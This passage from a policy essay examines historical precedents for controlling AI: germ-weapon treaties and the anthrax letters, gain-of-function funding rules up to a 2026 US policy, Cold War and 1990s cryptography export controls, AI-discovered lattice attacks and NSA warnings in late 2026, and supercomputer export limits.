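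Members of the convention spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections, and the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections could expose drug companies' trade secrets and would not catch a determined cheat, who could, as Ambassador Donald Mahley put it, hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The second objection is fair, given how small such a facility can be. But the US government also had secrets of its own. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that, to understand the threat, the government had been secretly building a small germ factory from commercially available equipment and copying a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called the projects defensive, and they may well have been, but a foreign inspector would have had trouble telling.

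Biopreparat is a bad precedent for an AI treaty that relies on promises. Violations could be easier to detect under an AI treaty, because a data centre for a large training run is easier to see than a germ laboratory. But as with a germ laboratory, inspectors would still have to determine the purpose of the work inside, because the same chips can train a model for medicine or for attacking networks.

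### The anthrax letters

In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American defence laboratories used to test vaccines.

The FBI spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The government eventually paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same institute. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, saying Ivins had acted alone.

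No court tested that conclusion. As part of the case, investigators had found a few unusual genetic variants among the spores in the letters, searched for them in more than a thousand laboratory samples, and traced the matches to a flask in Ivins's care. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this work at the FBI's request. Their 2011 report found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask as the source but said that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. They did not assess the rest of the evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

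If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from inside an army laboratory whose job was to defend against such attacks. Even if the FBI had the wrong man, the attacker mailed a strain that defence researchers had been studying. This is a reason to doubt that a dangerous technology is safer in military hands. Military custody keeps out many outsiders, but it gives trained insiders access, and a single insider may be able to carry out an attack.

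After the attack, Congress greatly increased spending on biodefence rather than trying to reduce the number of such laboratories, and many more people were soon handling dangerous pathogens with official approval.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between humans. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether that could change. Each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, had paid for both projects.

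Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen new abilities. Its defenders say it helps them recognise dangerous changes in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics think the benefits are small and that an escaped virus could cause the pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals Science and Nature to publish the findings without the details someone would need to replicate them. The board had never made such a request and could not enforce it. Like the voluntary review of cryptography papers, the request depended on the journals and authors agreeing. They agreed to delay publication, and flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to about a year.

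The plan proved difficult to carry out. Public health workers watching for dangerous strains needed the full results, but officials could not find a lawful way to share them with only the right people. Since 1985, American policy had been to leave federally funded basic research open unless the government classified it. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and voted to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

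The Dutch government could enforce European export rules, which required a licence to export sensitive technology, and it told Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal counted as such an export. He threatened to publish without a licence, then applied under protest and received one in April 2012. His university went to court to establish that basic science was exempt, and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether the exemption applied, so the dispute, like the Progressive case, left unsettled how far the state's power to stop a publication went.

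The viruses already existed by the time any official weighed in. The government had paid for the research it was now worried about, which suggests that officials reviewing the grants either missed the danger or accepted it. A state that intervenes at publication can at most limit who learns the method.

### Withholding the money

The next attempt came earlier in the research process. In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents. One exposed staff to live anthrax, and workers at another site found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked researchers funded from elsewhere to pause voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the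 pause with an extra review of risky proposals. Only a handful of projects went through that review in its first few years.

Covid then gave the subject far more political force, because many politicians were moved by the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory accident. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it did or came from animals. Stricter rules for federally funded laboratories were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for officials to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and in other countries without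 adequate oversight, and to suspend it everywhere else. Officials had 120 days to write a permanent policy.

The suspension began quickly and messily. In June, NIH (2025) told researchers that it would terminate the foreign projects the order described and suspend the others. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then cut the list to those they judged actually dangerous. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list of projects to be paused, according to an agency statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

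More than 40 awards had their funding suspended, and Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension. At least 22 of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease. The order's definition is probably part of the reason. It lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen resistant to a useful treatment, and researchers who study why tuberculosis drugs fail may have to work with resistant bacteria. The definition covers only research that "could result in significant societal consequences", but deciding what meets that condition takes a lot of judgment, and NIH's leaders had just told staff not to exercise judgment. Scientific groups led by the microbiologists' society ASM protested that the work already got close scrutiny and that stopping it left the country more vulnerable to disease.

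The permanent policy was due at the start of September 2025 but came out on 28 July 2026, as the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life sciences research in countries of concern. Its list includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

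Research that might produce one of the listed outcomes is classed separately as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency can fund it only after a new independent body has reviewed it and recommended changes to keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant-holders, gives the government 90 days to set up that body and 120 days to issue guidance. Projects already flagged stay paused until both are in place, which on this timetable means until at least mid-November 2026, when some will have been idle for well over a year.

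The objections remain. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, said that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat illness. The policy partly accommodates this view by exempting essential medical countermeasures and offering a faster review, within 30 days, for projects that are critical to national security or needed in an emergency. These exceptions are sensible, but a future government could use them to allow the research again.

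### What a funding ban leaves alone

A federal funding ban gives universities good reason to forbid risky work even when a private donor is paying. Most American university laboratories could not survive without federal grants. Under the new policy, if one scientist commits a violation, the whole institution can lose its current life sciences funding and be shut out for up to five years. Grant terms must also say that compliance is "material" to the government's payments, which makes it easier to bring fraud suits against anyone who lied to get the money.

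The U.S. government policy bans dangerous gain-of-function research only when the government funds it. A university that takes federal money must identify such work paid for by others and report it every year. A company or foundation with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. The policy's first footnote states that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. The 2025 order had asked for a strategy on privately funded work, with a draft law if necessary, within 180 days. More than 14 months later, the new policy still called for a working group to explore the options.

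Detection also depends largely on honesty. The scientist applying for a grant first decides whether the proposal is dangerous, and the institution certifies the answer. Agencies also check proposals, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of those that scientists judged not dangerous. These checks should catch careless applicants, but someone deliberately hiding an experiment would be much harder to catch, as the history of the weapons treaty suggests.

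Abroad, the United States can withdraw its own money and ask others to stop. If the policy had existed in 2011, Fouchier would have lost his American grant, but he could have carried on in Rotterdam with Dutch or European funds.

A Canadian experiment bypassed all of these controls. David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, thought that horsepox, a relative of smallpox not known to harm people, might provide a better smallpox vaccine. The virus had apparently died out in nature. His team rebuilt it using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier, with money from Tonix, an American drug company. The work cost roughly $100,000. Evans told a World Health Organization committee about it in late 2016, and the news became public in July 2017. The paper appeared in January 2018, after two leading journals had rejected it.

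Evans's purpose was medical and his virus was probably harmless, but the experiment worried people because of what it implied about smallpox. Smallpox killed about three in ten of those who caught it, and vaccination had eradicated it by 1980. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus, and governments have guarded those samples for decades as if they were the only source. Scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, so the horsepox experiment made it hard to argue that locking up the samples would be enough.

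The American funding pause was still in force when Evans did the work, but it didn't apply because the money was private, the laboratory was Canadian, and the pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS. The 2026 policy lists reconstituting an extinct pathogen among the prohibited outcomes, so an American university could not do the same work with a federal grant, though a drug company could still pay for it in Canada.

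The nearest thing to a choke point here is the supply of made-to-order DNA. Many suppliers check who the customer is and compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen orders this way, but it did not cover other buyers. Trump's order told officials to replace the framework within 90 days and find a way to extend screening to those buyers. Even good screening will become less effective as DNA-making machines become cheap enough for individual laboratories to own.

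Computer models may further weaken control by helping people design pathogens before they buy anything. The new policy applies once someone proposes to make such a design in a laboratory. Purely computational research is still allowed, even with federal funding, unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern. A White House group will monitor developments that combine biology and AI.

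## The attempt to restrict cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics of scrambling information so that only the intended reader can recover it. For most of the twentieth century, governments employed nearly everyone who was good at it. In the 1970s academics and companies began devising strong methods, and for more than twenty years the US government tried to limit their spread. That effort is probably the closest precedent for controlling AI as software, because an encryption program, like a trained model, is a file that anyone can copy. It is a poorer guide to controlling training runs, which, unlike inventing a cipher, require data centres.

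### An invention made twice

A traditional cipher uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The two sides therefore have to share the key beforehand, perhaps by courier, which is a burden for an army and impractical for strangers doing business over a network. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, realised that they might not need to share a key, because a recipient could in principle publish one key for scrambling messages and keep a different one for reading them. Ellis couldn't find the mathematics to do it. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found it in 1973, reportedly in about half an hour. The next year his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

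Cocks's method works because multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. In a toy version, the recipient picks 3 and 11, multiplies them and publishes the result, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the message "4", the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent. Nobody has published a way to split the product of two primes hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

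GCHQ told the US National Security Agency (NSA) about the discovery but otherwise kept it secret, and made little use of it because the computers of the day were too slow. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography and the key-agreement method that Williamson had already found. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT rediscovered Cocks's method, now known as RSA after their initials. Scientific American described it that August, and the MIT group offered a copy of their paper to any reader who sent a stamped envelope. GCHQ acknowledged its discovery only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

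Britain kept its discovery secret for 27 years, but its lead lasted only about six because outsiders working on the same problem found the same answer.

Governments were further ahead at breaking ciphers. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the NSA. IBM's designers discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened the cipher against it. The NSA already knew of the attack and asked IBM to keep it secret. Academics published it around 1990, more than fifteen years later.

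### Warnings, secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He warned that publishing work on cryptography, or presenting it at a symposium that October, might break arms export rules. Meyer gave his home address and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

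The IEEE passed the warning on to its authors. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but advised against letting two of his students present their papers, because a long court case could ruin a new career. Hellman read the papers himself while the students stood beside him. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for a few months, then resumed. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the arms rules to make private scientists get permission before publishing would violate the First Amendment.

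Cryptography had no equivalent of the "born secret" rule for nuclear information. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in July 1977, suggested a law giving his agency comparable authority over cryptographic research. Congress never passed one, so officials had to rely on laws written for other purposes.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 was the most direct of these. It requires the patent office to show sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure might harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government had no part in the work. An inventor who disobeys can face two years in prison. The office reviews each order annually and can renew it indefinitely. The inventor may claim compensation.

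In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. The order barred him from discussing his research. His chancellor protested, newspapers covered the story, and the government lifted the order in June. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director at the time, later conceded that it had been a mistake. A group of inventors in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, also received an order that April, for a cheap voice scrambler. The government withdrew that order in October.

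The Act is still in use. The patent office had slightly more than 6,000 secrecy orders in force in the early 2020s, compared with about 5,000 in the mid-2000s. Most cover government-funded inventions, whose owners have little reason to object. But the system depends on an inventor applying for a patent. An academic who publishes an idea without applying gives the patent office no chance to issue an order beforehand, and an order cannot make a published idea secret again.

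Inman then tried persuasion. A group set up by the American Council on Education proposed in 1981 that researchers send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the researchers could refuse. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the NSA objected to few of their papers.

The arrangement failed in 1989, when one person declined to cooperate. Ralph Merkle, who had been one of Hellman's two students at the symposium, was working for Xerox and had designed some fast ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish his paper on them, and the company agreed. But Xerox had already sent copies to outside reviewers, one of whom passed the paper to John Gilmore, a programmer in California. Gilmore posted it on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and within a day or so it had been copied to computers around the world.

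### Export rules and the length of keys

Export law gave the government much more leverage over companies than it had over professors. The State Department's list of munitions included encryption software, so a company needed a licence to sell a strong encryption program abroad, and the NSA advised on whether to grant it. Americans could still make, buy and use any cipher within the United States.

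In 1992 software companies and the NSA agreed on fast approval for mass-market programs with keys of no more than 40 bits. Engineers called these products "export-grade". A key of 40 bits is a string of 40 zeros and ones. Each position has two possible values, so the number of keys is 2 multiplied by itself 40 times:

2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776, or about 1.1 trillion

An attacker with a scrambled message can try one key after another until readable text appears, which on average takes half as long as trying every key. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message this way. It was protected by a 40-bit key in the export version of Netscape, then the leading web browser. The search took eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours using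 about 250 computers. They tested roughly 100 billion keys an hour, fast enough to try every possible key in 11 hours.

Each extra bit doubles the time needed to try every key. Goldberg's machines would have taken up to 22 hours to find a 41-bit key. A 56-bit key would have taken them up to about 82 years, which is 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as long as the 40-bit key he broke. Faster hardware reduces these times, but longer keys can offset the gain. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could test about 90 billion DES keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

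| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at Goldberg's 1997 rate | Full search at the EFF machine's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 11 hours | 12 seconds |
| 41 bits | 2.2 × 10¹² | 22 hours | 24 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 82 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 4 × 10²³ years | about 10²⁰ years |

Longer keys cost the user almost nothing. Netscape sold a 128-bit version in the United States, and foreigners got 40 bits only because the law required it. (RSA keys have to be much longer for the same protection, because an attacker factors a number rather than trying every key. A 3,072-bit RSA key is roughly as strong as a 128-bit key for an ordinary cipher.)

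Some companies looked for a compromise. The international edition of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys from 1996, but it attached 24 of those bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read. The agency therefore had 2⁴⁰ keys to search, while everyone else had 2⁶⁴, about 17 million times as many. The Swedish parliament and tax office used the program, and the NSA's partial access to its keys caused a scandal in Sweden in 1997.

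### PGP and the Clipper chip

Companies that depend on foreign sales usually obey export rules, but a volunteer who gives software away has no sales to lose. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt email with strong keys. He worried about a Senate bill that urged makers of communications equipment to give the government access to messages. A friend uploaded the program to American computer networks that June, and copies soon spread abroad.

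Customs investigators began looking at Zimmermann in 1993, and a grand jury in California considered whether he had exported a munition without a licence. The government dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. He had spent three years under threat of prison, and the investigation may well have discouraged others, but PGP kept spreading during that time. MIT Press printed its source code as a book in 1995. The government didn't restrict the export of printed books, so a later version left the United States legally as several thousand printed pages. Volunteers in Norway scanned them in 1997 and produced a working program.

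The Clinton administration tried another approach in April 1993, which was to let people have strong encryption as long as the government could get the keys. The NSA had designed the Clipper chip, a device for telephones, around a secret cipher with an 80-bit key. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field" containing its serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with a warrant could read the serial number, collect the two halves of the permanent key, recover the key for the call and listen in.

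To stop people from removing the field, the receiving chip would not work unless the field passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check was only 16 bits long, so a random fake would pass one time in 65,536. Blaze wrote a program that tried random fields until one worked, which took about 42 minutes on average. The two users could then use the NSA's strong cipher, and police who intercepted the message would recover nothing useful. This delay was too long for a phone call but tolerable for email or stored files.

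Blaze's finding embarrassed the government, but the chip's bigger problem was that hardly anyone wanted it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone whose keys were held by American officials, and Americans could use something else. The government bought most of the Clipper phones that AT&T sold. The administration insisted the scheme was voluntary, but in 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked Congress for a law guaranteeing access to encrypted messages within the United States. The House Intelligence Committee approved one. Another committee rejected a similar proposal, and the full House never voted on either. This was the closest the United States came to banning strong encryption at home.

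### Code as speech

After officials classified a computer program as a munition, programmers argued in court that it was also speech. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a well-known textbook on cryptography but would need a licence to export a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the back of the book. Karn sued, in one of the first such cases, and a federal judge ruled for the government in 1996.

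Daniel Bernstein challenged the licensing rules with more success. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had devised a cipher called Snuffle, and the State Department told him in 1993 that he would need a licence to publish the program. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. She also ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials could refuse a licence without firm standards, deadlines or review by a judge. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. That September the court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case with more judges. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a binding precedent.

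Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people mostly use source code to make a computer do something. In April 2000 the federal appeals court for his region reversed the ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court also said that national security interests could outweigh that protection in some cases. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

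The government never definitively lost in court. Two appeals courts treated source code as speech, which makes it risky for the government to require a licence before publication, but neither ruled out all restrictions on code. It is also unclear how far their reasoning applies to AI, because no one can read a model's weights and learn from them as a programmer can with source code.

The Clinton administration relaxed the rules in stages. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods and allowed exports of 56-bit products by companies that promised to add a way to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. On 14 January 2000 it lifted most of the remaining limits. Companies could now export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries such as Iran and North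 Korea. Anyone could post encryption source code online after telling the government where it was posted.

By then the export limits were also hurting American companies. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. To restrict foreign products too, American diplomats had persuaded 33 countries in December 1998 to agree on controls for mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits. But the governments applied the controls unevenly, and France, which had long restricted encryption at home, was already loosening its rules. In October 2000, after an open international competition, the US government chose a cipher designed by two Belgians to replace DES.

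### Whether two decades of delay was a success

Defenders of the controls can reply that they delayed the spread of strong encryption for over twenty years, which is a success by an intelligence agency's standards. From the late 1970s until 2000, most of the world's phone calls and emails travelled without strong encryption, and American and allied agencies could read much of this traffic. The export rules affected Americans too, because many companies put weak encryption into all their products to avoid making separate versions for export.

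The controls did not cause all of that delay. Before the web, few people outside banks and governments thought they needed encryption, and computers were slow. The patent on RSA, which expired in September 2000, also discouraged free encryption software in the United States. Export rules probably mattered most in the 1990s, when companies had strong encryption ready to sell and customers who wanted it. Even then, the rules slowed the use of cryptography much more than its development. Academics, many of them at American universities, published new methods throughout the period.

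In 2015, fifteen years after the export rules had changed, researchers found that many web servers still supported the weak export-grade encryption and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it. By then, breaking a 512-bit RSA key, the old export limit, cost about $100 in rented computing.

A second reply is that intelligence agencies found quieter methods, some of which they had used all along. From 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. Later the NSA turned to public standards. In 2006 the US standards agency approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that programs use to make keys. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a hidden number that would let them predict its output. Documents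 leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 described a programme costing about $250 million a year, whose aims included influencing commercial products and standards. The standards agency withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG in 2014.

This reply is largely right about surveillance, since the NSA could still intercept communications after losing the argument over exports. But a government that weakens a standard needs people to use that standard, so it does not want to stop the technology. Such methods are also risky. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that intruders had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced a constant in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG with their own, which would have let them read traffic that customers thought was private.

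The US government tried to keep the strongest cryptography from foreigners, but it never tried to halt the development of cryptography. It published DES in 1977 so that banks and businesses could protect themselves, and its own armed forces relied on encryption more than anyone. It still uses export law to keep technology from foreigners, and in June 2026 it required licences before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

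### The warnings of December 2026

A large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles, could break RSA and the other common public-key methods, though nobody has yet built one that large. The US government has therefore adopted "post-quantum" standards. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

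On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that unreleased versions of its Claude model had found. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards faster than any known method, but only with keys far larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is much slower than existing attacks, according to the company's statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic said the result made it less confident in the long-term security of "structured" lattices, the kind both standards use, while the other three papers made it more confident in unstructured ones.

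The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers, saw the results before publication and called the attack "galactic", computer scientists' term for a method that is faster in theory but useless in practice. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. The panel expected researchers to improve the attack but could not say whether they would ever make it practical. No human mathematician had independently checked the proofs. A computer had checked them against formal statements of the results, but only AI models had compared those statements with the papers.

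The NSA issued a more worrying but much vaguer warning on 2 December. It said leading AI companies had told the government of new findings that weaken some of the encryption in use today, and that these findings, together with quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. The agency added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

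The same day, the NSA signed a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. According to the statement, the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Reuters, in The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026), could not reconcile the two messages, and the agencies didn't answer its questions. The messages may be compatible, because an attack that is expensive, affects only some systems or still needs work could be serious for a military network whose data must stay secret for decades. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether the officials meant this.

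Reports also disagree about whether the NSA's advisory concerned Anthropic's lattice papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) links the two. But *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (Hindustan Times) reports that a US official told the Wall Street Journal the warning concerned a different discovery. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who said he had received a briefing, also described the warning and the papers as completely separate, according to *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* (IBTimes UK).

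The NSA's advice fits their account better, because the agency told everyone to adopt the new standards faster even though the lattice papers raise doubts about them. Prince advised assuming that anything that relies on RSA or elliptic curves, another common public-key method, is affected, and Cloudflare brought forward its own deadline for replacing them, from 2029 to 2027. This suggests a problem with the older methods, though perhaps a limited one. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken them, and that it accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for equipment that owners can't yet upgrade.

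The government says the discovery, whatever it was, came from companies. In the 1970s GCHQ and the NSA knew things about cryptography that outsiders took years to discover, and kept them secret. By 2026 AI developers were finding weaknesses and reporting them to the NSA. Anthropic had already reported in July that its Mythos Preview model had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a simplified version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Neither attack affected systems in use.

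The companies also gave the government something close to what Inman had wanted in 1981. They reported the discoveries privately and withheld the details, apparently without any law requiring it. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then publicly backed the government's advice. Cooperation is easier when a few large firms have the best tools and all depend on secure networks. It would be harder if many groups, some of them abroad, had models that could find the same weakness.

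Officials responded by asking people to replace their encryption, which addresses the weakness no matter who finds it next. Some cryptographers want the search for weaknesses to continue. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because the only reason to trust it is that it has survived such attacks.

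The NSA may have known about the flaw before any company did. It would have had good reason to say nothing while it could use the flaw against others, and to issue a warning once it learned that AI models could find it too. The public may not learn soon whether this happened, since GCHQ took 27 years to reveal that it had invented public-key cryptography.

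## Export limits on supercomputers and AI chips

The best argument that states could control AI as they control uranium is that training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which governments can count, license and refuse to sell. With encryption, governments had nothing left to withhold once the mathematics was public, because a cipher runs on any computer.

### Chips as a choke point

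A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 289 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Finishing sooner would take more chips, which few companies can supply. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Three firms make nearly all the fast memory used with these chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

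Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a standard unit, draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could verify limits on training because the chips are expensive and specialised and a frontier training run needs thousands of them.

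Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker object in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that AI has no hardware of its own that a state could restrict without also impeding ordinary computing. The comparison with uranium also weakens over time, because a given computing task takes fewer and cheaper chips every year, while physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs. Export officials faced this problem long before they were concerned with AI.

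### Supercomputers in the Cold War

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated limits on trade with communist countries through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members kept a common list of restricted goods, which each government enforced under its own laws. The list included powerful computers, which weapons designers and codebreakers used. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let an American company sell the Soviet Union a Cyber 76, one of the fastest computers of its day, although the buyer said it would be used for weather forecasting.

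The Soviet Union copied or smuggled much of what it couldn't buy. From 1972 Soviet-bloc factories made their own version of IBM's System/360, a design from 1964. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers intercepted parts of an American VAX computer bound for Moscow. Soviet computing still stayed many years behind. Export controls probably contributed to this, but so did central planning and the Soviet decision to copy old designs.

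In the early 1990s officials began to measure computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They weighted each operation by the length of the numbers it used, counting a 64-bit operation as 1 and a 32-bit operation as ⅔. A processor performing 300 million 32-bit operations a second scored 200 MTOPS. In 1991 the United States and Japan defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS. They raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, the year COCOM dissolved.

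The US government then sorted countries into groups. For military buyers in countries such as Russia and China, it announced these limits, above which an exporter needed a licence:

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit. Apple ran an advertisement that showed the machine surrounded by tanks and boasted that the government had classed it as a weapon. President Clinton had announced a higher limit that summer, but it took effect only months later because Congress had given itself half a year to review such changes. In 2000 Japan required permits to export Sony's PlayStation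 2 games console, fearing that someone could use its graphics hardware to guide missiles.

Engineers also learned to build fast computers by linking slower processors. After the US government refused India's leading science institute a Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, the Indian government founded a laboratory that in 1991 produced the PARAM 8000. It was built from specialised British processors that export officials had not seen a need to block. In 1994, two NASA researchers linked 16 ordinary personal computers to make a cheap substitute for a supercomputer.

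By 2006 the US government had replaced MTOPS with a new measure, but it still refused sales to particular buyers. In 2015 it blocked Intel from supplying chips to upgrade China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A year later another Chinese machine, built with Chinese-designed processors, became the fastest.

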